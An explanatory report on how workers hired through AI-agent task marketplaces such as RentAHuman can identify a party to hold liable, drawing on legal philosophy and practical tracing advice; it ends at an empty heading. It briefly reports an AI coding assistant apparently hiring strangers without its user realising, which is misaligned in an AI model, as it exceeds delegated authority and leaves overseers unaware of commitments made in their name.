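# Recourse for people hired by AI agents: finding a party who can be held responsible

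## How an AI agent hires a person, and who stands behind it

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and pursues a goal in several steps, using outside services to do things such as search a database, send a message or place an order. Since early 2026, agents have also been able to hire people. Several websites let an agent post a paid task, choose someone to do it, check the photographs they send back and release the money, without needing a person's approval at any step. Typical tasks are small, such as photographing a shopfront, collecting a parcel or holding up a sign.

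If the worker is not paid, or is hurt on the job, she needs someone to claim against, and that cannot be the agent. A person or company started the agent, but she may not know who it was.

In this report, the *operator* is the person or company that sets an agent to work and on whose behalf it acts. The *developer* is the company that makes the underlying AI model or the agent software, and it may not know about the operator's task. The *marketplace* is the website or app that lists tasks and handles payment. A *requester account* is the marketplace account used to post a task, whether a person or an agent controls it. The *worker* is the human who does the task, whatever their status in employment law. A *responsible party* is a person or legal entity that the worker can identify, reach and legally compel to pay or answer for what the agent did.

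### RentAHuman

The best-documented marketplace of this kind is RentAHuman. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, built it in a day and a half and launched it with his co-founder Patricia Tani on 1 February 2026, according to Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. In a launch post that appears in ForkLog's *AI Agents Can Now Hire Humans via New Platform*, Liteplo wrote that for an agent, renting a person is "as simple as one MCP call". MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Early offers included $100 to hold a sign in a crowded place and $5 for photographs of things an AI would find confusing. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a gimmick. The startup accelerator Y Combinator has since taken the company into its spring 2026 batch, and Y Combinator's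 *RentAHuman* page lists a team of three in San Francisco.

RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, claims more than 787,000 profiles listing over 100 countries, but these are the company's own figures, and profiles are free to create. There is much less work than there are profiles. In March, Becher reported more than 590,000 registered workers and 11,300 active "bounties" (posted tasks), while Tani put the number of completed jobs at more than 5,500.

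The site's bounty count may also be inflated. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every publicly visible posting on 20 February and found 303. One posting can have places for many workers (some social media tasks had 500), and the 303 postings had 12,049 places in total. The home page gave the same number as its total of bounties, so the site seems to have been counting places, though the two researchers could not confirm this.

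### One hire, step by step

Suppose an operator asks an agent to find out whether a shop across the country is still in business. The agent can search the web and perhaps phone the shop, but it cannot visit.

To use RentAHuman, an agent needs a key, a string of characters that identifies a requester account. In Sazabi's *RentAHuman*, which explains how to connect Sazabi's own agent to the marketplace, the user first creates an account and a key there. The key lets the agent search for people, post bounties, message workers, put money into escrow and release it. Sazabi warns users that the key can be used to hire workers and trigger payments, and advises them to keep the connection read-only unless they want the agent to act. In this setup, then, a person has given the agent its authority to hire. That may not be true on every marketplace. On RentAPerson, software can send a command to register,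 according to the list of commands on Open Skill Index.

According to Becher, the agent then searches the directory of workers by location and hourly rate, and either messages one person directly or posts a bounty with instructions for anyone to apply. In the February sample, the median price was $25 per worker. About a third of the postings (99 of 303) came through the channels meant for software, and the rest came through the ordinary website. Mehta and Deshkumar treat that third as a minimum for automated postings, because an agent can also use the website through a browser. But they add that a person can use the software channels too, so the channel is evidence of automation but not proof.

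Once people have applied, requesters on RentAHuman can pick an applicant themselves or let their agent do it. Acceptance matters to the worker because until then she has only applied. One of the two researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot, and never heard back.

After the job, the worker sends proof, usually a photograph with a time stamp or location data. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 task listings from a snapshot taken on 31 May, nearly all of them from RentAHuman. Requesters asked for some action in the physical world in 48.5% of the listings, photo proof in 37.1%, and proof of the worker's identity in 30.9%. The snapshot was not a random sample, so these percentages may not hold for the whole market.

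RentAHuman's home page describes a requester who reviews the evidence and confirms that the work matches the task. When the requester is an AI agent, the reviewer may be software. Mehta and Deshkumar found seven postings from a system called GroundAssist that had workers telephone an organisation and send structured answers to a web address. Some of the addresses pointed back to the requester's own computer, which would make sense to a program waiting for input but not to a human reader, so quite possibly no person ever read those answers.

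The last step is payment. The money is held in *escrow*, meaning that a third party keeps it until agreed conditions are met, in this case approval of the work. Where the agent approves the work, it also triggers the payment. RentAHuman takes a cut of each payout. Reports of the payment method have changed over the year. The Decoder reported stablecoins (cryptocurrency pegged to an ordinary currency) at launch, and Becher in March listed cryptocurrency, the payment company Stripe and platform credits. In July, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported, after a check of the payment page, that it used ordinary card and bank-transfer systems. This helps a worker looking for a responsible party, because a bank account has a named holder, which an anonymous crypto wallet may lack.

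### Two tasks from October 2026

In October someone stood in a square in central Budapest for two hours holding a sign that read, in Hungarian and English, "An AI hired me for this job." Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist working on a doctorate, had offered $70 for the job. He told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that he had come across the site in his research and wanted to test it. Despite the sign's wording, Weiler had the idea and put up the money, so the sign-holder would have had someone to go to if the payment had failed.

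The second task, in Porto, offered €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes, without blocking traffic or entrances, and to film it. Someone did it. The posting gave no reason, so the worker could not tell whether it was meant to produce footage for training a model, to test whether anybody would turn up, or as a joke. Not knowing the purpose is tolerable for ten minutes of walking in a public square, but it would be less tolerable if the task were to photograph a particular front door every morning.

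Weiler's case may be the more typical of the two, since Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents.

### Who knows what

Six parties can stand in the chain between the goal and the finished errand. None of them necessarily sees all of it.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | How the model or agent software works; often nothing about a particular hire | What the software is able to do, and the terms of its use |
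| Operator | The goal and the reason for it; perhaps not every task the agent posts | The agent's instructions, its budget, and whether it keeps running |
| Requester account holder | The account's login, key and history | Whether the agent can post and pay from that account |
| Marketplace | Which account lies behind each display name, and through which channel each task arrived | Who may open an account, what they may post, and the rules for escrow |
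| Payment company | Whose card or bank account the money comes from, and whose it reaches | Whether a payment goes through |
| Worker | The task text, a display name, the price | Whether to take the task, and how to carry it out |

One person can fill several of these roles. Someone who runs an agent from his own account is both operator and account holder, so a worker who finds him has found both. The roles can also be split between people, as when a freelance programmer connects a client's agent through the programmer's own account. The account then leads the worker to the programmer, even though the task was for the client.

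An operator may not know that their AI agent has hired anyone. The February postings included seven software and design tasks from an account with the display names "Cursor Agent" and "User". The tasks had apparently come from an AI assistant inside a code editor. Mehta and Deshkumar think the person using the editor may never have realised that the assistant was hiring strangers to do parts of the work, though they cannot rule out that a human was directing it. If the person did not realise, they could not have told a worker why she had been hired.

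The worker knows least of all about who is behind a task. She sees a display name, which is easy to change. The busiest account in the software channels posted 20 tasks under three names ("User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor"), with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. RentAHuman's servers attach an identifier to every posting based on how the requester logged in, so the company could have connected the three names, but a worker reading the task text could not. In nearly a third of YeckehZaare's listings, the worker had to prove her identity to a requester she might be unable to identify.

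### Why the agent cannot be the one who answers

A lawsuit needs a defendant that can receive court papers, have a judgment entered against it, and lose property if it fails to pay. The law gives this standing, called legal personality, to human beings from birth and to companies when they register under a statute. No legal system extends it to an AI agent, as the lawyer writing in JURIST points out. He argues that when an agent posts a task and a person accepts, the other party to the contract must therefore be someone other than the agent, and the candidates are the developer who built it, the company that owns the account, or the marketplace. Choosing among them requires *attribution*, the legal step that treats an act of software as the act of a person or company.

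Becher also writes of agents paying workers from their own digital wallets, and the software can hold the password and send the funds. But ownership is a legal right that software can't hold, so the money in the wallet belongs to some person or company, ordinarily whoever put it there. A worker could therefore collect nothing on a judgment against the agent, but might collect on one against the wallet's owner.

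A worker hired by an AI agent needs a legal person to hold responsible, which can be a human being or a registered company. An article in JURIST recalls a thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who in 1986 imagined a corporation that replaces its staff with machines, hands its decisions to computers and finally buys back all its own shares, so that it has no employees or owners. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this. A worker whom such a company failed to pay could still sue it, because it would still be a registered entity with a name and perhaps some assets. Similarly, a worker hired by an agent acting for a registered company can sue the company, even if no human there ever looked at her task.

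*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes a similar division from the technical side. It describes an agent as a model, the software around it and the environment it acts on, all operating under authority delegated by a user or institution. It separates the people the agent affects from the one who delegated that authority, because those affected need their own ways to get notice, object and obtain a remedy. A hired worker fits awkwardly into this scheme because she is both the agent's means of acting in the physical world and one of the people it can harm.

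### When a company signs the contract

A worker hired by an AI agent can still know who her employer is. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, the AI research company Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and left the rest to an agent called Luna, which posted the job listings and held the phone interviews. The shop opened on 1 April 2026. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* quotes a part-time employee who was one of three. The headcounts differ, but in all three accounts Luna picked the staff and Andon Labs runs the shop.

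Lichtenberg writes that Andon Labs itself is the legal employer and guarantees the staff their pay. This account is based on the company's own statements, one of which reads, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." Andon Labs also has a café in Sweden run by an agent. The company's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, says the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

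Luna advertised, compared candidates and chose whom to hire, much as an agent on RentAHuman does. But a worker in Luna's shop knows from her first day which company to claim against if her wages go unpaid, because that company is named as her employer. Workers on a task marketplace lack that certainty because of how people have set up the hiring, not because the technology requires it. Andon's staff have continuing jobs, though, and an employment contract would be a lot of paperwork for a $25 errand, while naming a company on the posting would take much less.

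### An invented case

In this invented example, a woman in New York finds work on a marketplace like the ones above. Over 60 days she does ten tasks at $90 each. Each task is to go to a warehouse, photograph the equipment and upload the pictures. A single agent posts all ten, five under each of two display names. The site doesn't show her that the two names belong to the same agent, and neither is the name of a person or company she can look up.

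The first six payments arrive, $540 in all. The last four, worth $360, do not. On the tenth task she breaks an ankle.

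## Why a worker is owed someone who can answer

The woman in the invented case has not been paid for four tasks she did, has broken an ankle, and does not know who set the agent to work. Most people would say that somebody should answer to her. "Answer" can mean three things, and she could get any one of them without the other two.

### Explanation, sanction and compensation

She may want to know why the payments stopped after the sixth task and what the photographs were for. A person who owes her that explanation is *answerable* to her. She may want a party that a court, a regulator or the marketplace can punish, for example with a fine or by closing an account, and that party is *accountable*. Or she may want her $360 and the cost of treating her ankle, and whoever must pay those is *liable*. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) uses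 "moral accountability" for what this section calls answerability, the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people.

The invented case could continue in several ways. The agent might message her that the last four sets of photographs failed its check because the serial numbers on the equipment were out of focus. She would then have an explanation, possibly a true one, but no money and nobody willing to look at the original files. Or the marketplace might discover that both display names belong to one account and close it. Whoever ran the account would lose it, but she would still have no explanation and no pay. Or the marketplace might send her $360 as a goodwill payment. She would then have her pay, but the operator would have lost nothing and could treat the next worker the same way.

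The agent's message doesn't explain much. According to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), people who call someone responsible may mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that she is a fit target for reactions such as resentment, gratitude, blame and praise. An agent can report that some photographs failed a check, but only the operator can say why anyone wanted such a strict check, or decide to make an exception.

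Even on a $90 errand, a worker has good reason to ask what the task is for. JURIST describes how someone could use an agent to track a person's movements. One worker notes when the person leaves a building each morning, another photographs an address the person visits in the afternoon, and a third notes which car is parked outside a house at night. Each errand looks harmless, and no worker sees enough to know otherwise.

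### Reasons for a duty to name someone

One argument is that a worker may need to know who the other party is before she can properly consent to a contract. Not every contract requires this. People buy fruit from market stalls without learning the stallholder's name, and nobody thinks those sales are void. But the buyer can see the fruit before she pays, and afterwards neither side owes the other anything. A worker on a task marketplace does the work first and gets the money later. She is in effect lending her labour to a stranger, and a lender has an obvious interest in who the borrower is. The client's name may also affect whether she wants the job at all. The invented worker might have refused if she had known that the client was a rival of the warehouse's owner.

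A worker could consent to not knowing who is behind a job if the posting said plainly that nobody would tell her, and for some tasks that seems fine. Such consent is less convincing where workers far outnumber tasks, as on RentAHuman, because a worker who insists on a name will lose the job to someone who doesn't. Still, the need for consent alone supports only a duty to tell workers, before they accept, either who the operator is or that they won't find out.

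A simpler argument is about enforcement. A right to $360 is worth nothing to the worker if she has nobody to claim it from. She needs a party with what *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) calls *addressability*, meaning that others can identify the party, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. People are addressable through their bodies, names and identity documents, and companies through their registration and headquarters. A display name that the requester can change at will does not make the requester addressable. The argument is hard to dispute, but it establishes only that someone must be reachable and able to pay. A marketplace that guaranteed every worker's pay would meet that requirement even if the operator stayed anonymous.

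Republican political philosophers (the name has nothing to do with the American party) have a different complaint. They hold that a person is unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over her, even if he never uses it badly, and they call this domination. The standard example is a slave with a kind master, who lives as she pleases but only because he lets her. On this view, the invented worker already had a grievance during the first six tasks, when she was being paid on time, because the requester could have rejected her photographs for any reason or none and she would have had nobody to challenge.

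Domination is a strong word for a requester's power over a worker who can refuse the job, as anyone could with the €9 walk in front of Porto's city hall. But being able to refuse protects her much less once she has finished the job and is waiting for approval, or has come to rely on the income. The republican argument also supports a slightly different remedy from disclosure. On this view, she needs a person with the power to reconsider a decision, because she could know the operator's name and address and still have no way to get it reversed.

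An operator whom nobody can find also has little reason to care about harm to the worker. Whoever posted the invented tasks kept $360 and did not have to ask whether the warehouse was safe to walk around in. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue more generally that the more easily people who design, regulate and run complex systems can avoid blame, the less incentive they have to prevent harm and the less likely victims are to be compensated. Ratings might partly make up for the lack of a name, since a requester known for not paying would struggle to attract workers. But if a bad record attaches only to a display name, the requester can drop the name, and the busiest software account in the February sample of RentAHuman postings used three. How often operators change names to escape a bad record is unknown and can't be learned by counting postings.

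These arguments don't all support the same duty. A marketplace guarantee would address unenforceable pay but do little about domination, and it would improve incentives only if the marketplace recovered the money from the operator. Having an operator the worker can name and reach would address more of these problems than any substitute, which seems the best argument for making disclosure the default.

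### Responsibility gaps

Some philosophers worry that an operator might be easy to find and still not deserve blame. According to a 2023 post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), it is difficult to make a clear case against the institution that deployed a system or any one of the programmers who built it, even though it is tempting to turn to them because the system itself cannot be accountable.

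Matthias argued that a person is justly responsible only for what she can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, so the user answers for the results if it behaves as described, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. This division doesn't work for a machine that learns in use. Matthias imagined a self-adjusting lift system that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that delay. When nobody has enough control to be justly blamed, there is what Matthias called a *responsibility gap*. Software agents add a further difficulty, because they act out of their creator's sight and the creator may learn of a fault only much later.

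JURIST finds a similar gap in agents that hire people. An agent given a broad goal may produce an unlawful instruction that the operator never wrote or reviewed and could not have predicted. Criminal liability generally depends on intent, knowledge or recklessness, and civil liability on what the defendant should have foreseen. This may make it hard to prosecute the operator, but it is much less of an obstacle for a worker who wants her pay. Someone who gives an agent a budget and the means to hire can foresee that it will run up debts to the people it hires, and a person can owe a debt without having done anything blameworthy. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so his argument does not address the difference between owing a debt and being to blame.

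The ankle injury is a harder case because nobody may have been able to foresee the fall. Matthias says that when an accident is nobody's fault, society doesn't ascribe responsibility and bears the cost collectively, for example through taxation or insurance. If the invented worker has no insurance and no public scheme covers her, she bears the cost herself.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think there are at least four gaps:

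- **Culpability:** people cause harm together, but each has a legitimate excuse.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain what happened, like a doctor who can't give reasons for a diagnosis that came from software.
- **Public accountability:** officials cannot explain a decision to the public, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software behind it.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it.

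They also deny that machine learning is the only cause of these gaps. Bureaucracies and companies can produce them too, through the "problem of many hands", in which many people each contribute a little and none seems responsible for the whole. The chain behind an errand on RentAHuman can have this problem, and would even if the agent followed simple fixed rules. The gap in active responsibility fits the case of the person whose code editor may have been hiring strangers without that person noticing.

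Other philosophers are less worried. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates such a gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new technological entities. He may be right about moral practice, but a worker who learns to blame the agent still can't collect from it. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that there will be gaps in culpability but compare them to a bridge that collapses despite everyone's reasonable precautions, which people accept as long as the risk was as low as technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody yet knows whether we can set standards of reasonable care for AI as we can for bridges. For some precautions, though, the standard is clearer. Putting a working contact on a task posting takes almost no effort, so an operator who left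 it out would find it hard to claim that he had done everything reasonable.

Nyholm and Lang, with a co-author, suggest that people involved in using opaque healthcare AI should voluntarily take on some responsibility for outcomes that are not strictly their fault. An operator could do the same by promising in the job posting to honor whatever the agent agrees to. But the promise would be voluntary, and the operators most likely to leave workers unpaid are the least likely to make it.

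The invented worker's main problem is that she doesn't know who the operator is, and none of these gaps describes that. The operator may have planned all along not to pay for the last four tasks, with full knowledge and control. In that case, there is no philosophical doubt that the operator is to blame.

### When the blame falls on the nearest human

If people can't see who controls a system, they may blame whoever is closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in which this happened. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who protects a complex system by absorbing the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it.

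One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the staff inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish agrees that the staff made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and the managers who had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

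Elish writes about people who supervise machines, but a worker who takes instructions from one has, if anything, less control. Suppose that in the invented case the warehouse's owner sees a stranger photographing equipment and calls the police. The officers will find the woman, and she can give them only a display name for whoever hired her.

Disclosure could create its own crumple zone. If the rule required only a human's name on every posting, an operator could pay someone a small fee for the use of their name. That person would be what Elish calls a "liability sponge", and the worker would have a defendant with no money and no control over the agent. So the rule must require the posting to name a party that controls the agent or can pay for what it does, and preferably both.

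### What the personless corporation shows

The responsible party does not have to include any humans, at least if the worker only wants money. Meir Dan-Cohen's 1986 thought experiment about a company that ends up with no staff and no owners helps to show why. As *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells it, Personless Corporation, a widget maker, continues to give to charity and support political candidates after the last human has gone. It can also still enforce its contracts, and must still perform its obligations under them.

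Dan-Cohen used the story to show how little a corporation resembles a person, and he suggested that "intelligent machine" might be a better metaphor. The story also separates the three things a worker may want. Personless Corporation could pay her or compensate her for an injury, and a regulator could fine it. But nobody there could explain why it wanted the photographs, if explaining means giving one's own intentions and beliefs.

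Some legal scholars have dismissed the story as implausible. Reyes answers that blockchain technology and machine learning now make something close to it possible. Even if it never comes true, the story shows what the law requires of a company. An AI agent that no company or person stands behind might act much as Personless Corporation does, but a worker could not sue it unless the law gave it legal personality.

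JURIST also draws from Dan-Cohen the lesson that an arrangement should be judged by who actually controls it, regardless of the paperwork. By that test, having a company to sue can be less reassuring than it seems. An operator could register a company, put $50 in its account, and have his agent hire in its name. A worker would then formally have a defendant, but she could recover at most $50 of a $360 claim, and a claim for a badly broken ankle would hardly be worth filing.

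### Whose duty it is

The operator has the duty to disclose who the agent works for, even though the worker deals with the agent. A duty needs someone who suffers the consequences of breaking it, and an agent can't. The agent can make the disclosure on the operator's behalf, but if it gives a false name, the operator should answer for that too.

Another, practical reason is that the agent may not have the right name to give, as when its account belongs to a freelance programmer and the task is for his client. The client then has to make sure the posting names the right party, or the programmer has to agree to answer to the worker in the client's place.

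An operator who doesn't know that his agent is hiring can't disclose the hire, but he could have found out what the software was able to do before connecting it to an account with money in it. His duty therefore starts when he gives the agent its authority. Developers and marketplaces can help him meet it. For example, a developer could prevent the software from hiring anyone until the operator has entered a name. Whether the worker should see that name at once or only when something goes wrong depends partly on the operator's privacy.

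### Hidden buyers and payment in advance

Businesses have long made deals through go-betweens without disclosing it. A property company may buy up a street through someone else so that the last owners don't raise their prices. Lawyers call the company an *undisclosed principal*, a party for whom someone else makes a contract without the other side knowing. If that is acceptable, why should a worker be entitled to know who hired her?

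The seller in such a deal can sue the go-between, a person or company that made the contract in its own name and is ordinarily bound by it. When the go-between is an AI agent, there is no such defendant. The comparison does show that the worker doesn't always need to know who the ultimate client is. If the freelance programmer puts his own name on the posting and accepts liability for the pay and for any injury, his client can stay unnamed, as the property company does.

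The other objection is that workers would not need the operator's name if they were paid in full before starting, because they would have no debt to collect. In the invented case, the worker would have received all $900 at the start, and the dispute over the last four tasks could not have cost her $360. Escrow is different because the agent still decides whether to release the money. With advance payment, operators would risk sending money to strangers for photographs that might never arrive. They would probably respond by demanding more proof of identity from workers, which many listings already do.

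The objection is a good one for small, safe jobs. If a worker already has $70 in her account and only has to hold a harmless sign in a public square, knowing the operator's name would add little. The objection is much weaker for the warehouse job, where the worker would still have a broken ankle and no idea what the photographs were for. If the job turned out to be unlawful, the advance payment might look like evidence that she had known. An operator could also buy accident insurance for each task in advance, but an insurer will usually want to know whom it is dealing with and what the work involves, so at least one company would then have the operator's name.

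## Finding out who hired you

To claim unpaid money or sue over an injury, a worker needs the responsible party's legal name and an address where someone can deliver court papers. A display name such as "AnalogLabor" gives her neither. If the operator doesn't volunteer them, she has to search for them herself. The best time to start is before she accepts the job, while she can still turn it down.

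### Before accepting: what the listing shows

RentAHuman's public data include the task, the price, a display name and a label for the type of requester, such as "human". Two studies have recorded these labels, which are almost no help in finding a responsible party.

Mehta and Deshkumar compared the label with the identifier that RentAHuman's servers attach to each posting, which is harder to fake. Of the 303 postings in their February sample, 300 were labeled "human", including all 99 that came through software channels (52 with a key and 47 through MCP). "Human" was apparently the default, so workers could not use the label to tell whether a posting came through software.

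YeckehZaare's sample is larger and three months newer. It contains the 779 listings left from 981 after promotional posts and other entries that offered no task were removed. Of these, 676 were labelled "human", 72 had a label naming an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". The 72 appeared under only 20 display names, some of which also appeared on listings labelled "human".

The share of listings with an agent label rose from zero in February to 9% in May. More agents may have been posting, the site may have changed its labels, or requesters may have become more candid. The samples can't separate these explanations. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the software channels' share fell to 24% after the launch week, still well above 9%. If that share held until May, most postings from software still carried some other label.

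Both samples have serious limits. The February one covers 14 days, and 57% of its postings date from the launch week, when many people were probably just trying the site out. It also can't show whether a person was directing the software. The May sample is not random, some of the searches behind it failed, and requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779 listings. In both studies, two people independently coded what the task in each listing involved, and they mostly agreed. But nobody checked who the requesters were or asked them, so the share who would give a name on request is unknown.

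RentAHuman's founder, Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that the company can tell agents from humans because its users "identify themselves". In the same article, YeckehZaare warned that nobody can verify accounts' labels from the public data. In February, the account posting as "Claude" was also labeled "human". Even if the label were accurate, a worker would learn only that some human had posted the job, which doesn't help much if she needs to sue him.

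### What the marketplace asks of a requester

The marketplace may not know the operator's name either. Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, a copy of RentAHuman's instructions for connecting an agent, describes two ways to open an account. The agent can generate a code, which an operator enters on the website to link the two. Or the agent can register by itself with a name and an email address.

Once connected, the software can create several identities, switch between them and delete them. Each identity has its own cryptographic key, which stops anyone else from posting under it. A worker could therefore be sure that two messages came from the same agent without knowing who runs it.

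Other marketplaces ask for more information. Amazon Mechanical Turk is an older site for small online tasks, and its *Participation Agreement* requires complete and accurate registration details and links every requester to an Amazon or Amazon Web Services account. A worker may see only a display name, but Amazon should have a real name on file.

RentAHuman seems more concerned with who the workers are than with who hires them. The lawyer writing in JURIST tried to sign up from Iran and saw a message that bounties were not available in his country. On its home page, RentAHuman advises people who hire to check a worker's profile verification, but it gives workers no matching advice there.

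The site's badges don't help workers find out who hired them. In February the site was selling workers a "verified" status for $9.99 a month, according to Hindustan Times' *I applied to work for an AI*. Mehta and Deshkumar saw the site's "certified" badge on several of the postings they had classed as abusive.

### What to ask, and when to stop

Before accepting a task, a worker can ask the requester, "Which person or company is hiring me, what is their address, and whom do I contact there if I'm not paid or I get hurt?" An agent may answer at once, but it could give a false name, so she should check the answer somewhere other than in the agent's messages. If the agent names a company, she can find the phone number on the company's own website and call to ask whether the company posted the task.

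Some answers are good reasons to turn the job down:

- **The name of a product.** "I'm Claude" identifies an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic is the developer and may know nothing about the task.
- **A company that does not exist, or that denies posting the task.**
- **A request to move to WhatsApp or Telegram, or to take payment outside the site.** The marketplace would then have no record of what the two sides agreed. Of the 303 February postings, 18 did something like this, and Mehta and Deshkumar had classed all 18 as security risks.
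- **A request for secrecy, or for work under another person's name.** One posting offered $60 an hour to someone who would attend job interviews as somebody else.

A requester who ignores the question is harder to judge. The worker should be most reluctant to go ahead if the job takes her onto private property, requires a copy of her passport, or lasts for weeks.

She may also get many messages and learn little from them. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, applied on RentAHuman to deliver flowers to Anthropic's office for $110. According to Futurism's *Boss Moves*, the requester accepted him almost immediately, and the job turned out to be a publicity stunt for an AI startup that the article doesn't name. The requester appeared as an agent called Adi. When Rogers hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body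 to AI agents and earns nothing*. The email may have been the most useful for tracing the requester, because the part of an address after the @ sign often belongs to a company.

### During the task: what to save

A requester can edit or cancel a RentAHuman listing after posting it, and an agent can do both by command. The worker should therefore save everything before she starts and keep the copies outside her marketplace account, which she could lose.

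| What to save | How it can help later |
| --- | --- |
| The full listing, with its web address and the date | Proves what the requester offered; lets the marketplace find the account |
| The account identifier, if she can get it | Can connect listings under different display names |
| All messages, including email notifications | May contain names, promises, email addresses and links |
| The original photo and video files | Often record the time and place, which a screenshot loses |
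| Payment references, amounts and dates | Let the marketplace or payment company look up the payer |
| Any web address to which she sent results | May belong to the operator's company |

The identifier is the item workers are most likely to miss, because it isn't in the task text. In February, however, RentAHuman's data feed included it for every posting, and anyone could read the feed without logging in. If that is still true, a worker or friend with some technical skill could look it up there.

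In the invented case, if both display names share an identifier, the woman can treat all ten tasks as dealings with one account. Two different identifiers would be weak evidence that she dealt with two agents, because one agent can hold several identities.

Mehta and Deshkumar found outside links in 33 of the 303 postings, and one busy account used a website's domain as its display name. A domain like that is a good lead because the worker can check the website for a legal notice or terms of service, which usually name a company. She can also look up who registered the domain, although many owners pay to hide their details.

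GroundAssist, the system that had workers make phone calls, gave out addresses that were much less useful. Some were temporary addresses from the internet company Cloudflare, and only Cloudflare could connect them to a customer. Others pointed back to the requester's own computer, so they couldn't be traced to anyone.

### Afterwards: asking the marketplace

If the money doesn't arrive, the worker should write to the marketplace with the listing addresses, the dates and the amount owed. She can ask for the requester's legal name and address and, if the marketplace won't give them, ask it to forward her claim. She should also ask it to preserve the account's records. That request may not bind the marketplace, but it makes a later deletion harder to excuse.

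Many marketplaces will not tell workers who hired them just because they ask. WorkWhile, an American app for shift work, requires a valid subpoena (a legal order to hand over evidence) before it will release even basic user information, according to its *Law Enforcement Government Agency Support Guidelines*. Those guidelines are for government agencies, and a private worker is unlikely to get easier terms. The freelance marketplace Upwork says in its *Subpoena protocol* that it will comply with civil subpoenas if they are properly served and the court has jurisdiction over Upwork.

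A marketplace may be more willing to disclose who hired a worker if she reports an injury than if she reports a debt. Taskrabbit, a marketplace for household jobs, reserves the right to disclose a user's details "in our sole discretion" to a relevant third party if it has reason to believe there has been an injury, according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *TaskRabbit Privacy Policy*. Taskrabbit doesn't have to disclose them, but a worker with a broken ankle can cite the clause. If the invented worker's marketplace has a similar clause, her letter should mention the ankle before the $360.

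A worker in the European Union can also ask a company, free of charge, who has received her personal data. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. In January 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against the Austrian postal service that a company must normally name the actual recipients if the person asks for them. Those recipients include a requester who received her profile, her identity document or a video of her face.

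The marketplace has a month to answer and can extend the deadline in complicated cases. It might reply that it has only an email address, or that naming a private individual would violate that person's privacy. But the request is free, so it makes sense to send one before paying a lawyer. The woman in the invented case lives in New York, where she has no equivalent right.

### The payment trail and company registers

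Somebody has to fund the task, even if the agent opened the account by itself. According to Pkg Stats, when an agent with a standard RentAHuman account hires someone directly, it receives a link to a Stripe checkout page. The task is then paid for with a card that belongs to someone. Enterprise customers pay after the work is done, so the marketplace is giving them credit and presumably knows more about them.

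The worker's bank statement will probably show the marketplace or Stripe as the sender, because the money passed through escrow. She can't identify the cardholder from this by herself, but the marketplace or a court can use the payment reference to ask Stripe about a particular payment. In the invented case, the six payments that arrived may be the best lead to whoever withheld the other four.

Cryptocurrency payments leave a different trail. Hindustan Times found in February that RentAHuman workers had to connect a crypto wallet to be paid, and that agents could pay only in Bitcoin or Ethereum. Both currencies record every transfer on a public ledger, so the worker can see which wallet sent the money. If that wallet belongs to the marketplace, she has traced the payment only as far as the marketplace. If it belongs to the operator, someone can sometimes trace the funds to an exchange where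 he bought them. Large exchanges generally check their customers' identity documents but won't show them to a stranger.

The worst combination is an anonymous developer, computers in another country, and payment in cryptocurrency, which HRD's *AI’s latest side hustle* raises as a possibility. A $360 claim is very unlikely to justify tracing that developer.

Once the worker has a company name, she should look it up in an official register. Britain's Companies House is free to search and gives a company's exact name, registered office and directors. American companies register with individual states, most of which have a free online search. A state's entry usually names a *registered agent*, a person or firm that accepts court papers for the company. A business that trades under another name may have filed it with a state or county as a "doing business as" name.

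Many companies have similar names, so the worker needs more than a name to connect a company in the register to her task, such as a matching web domain or office address. A private individual who runs an agent won't be in a company register.

### Court orders that make someone name a user

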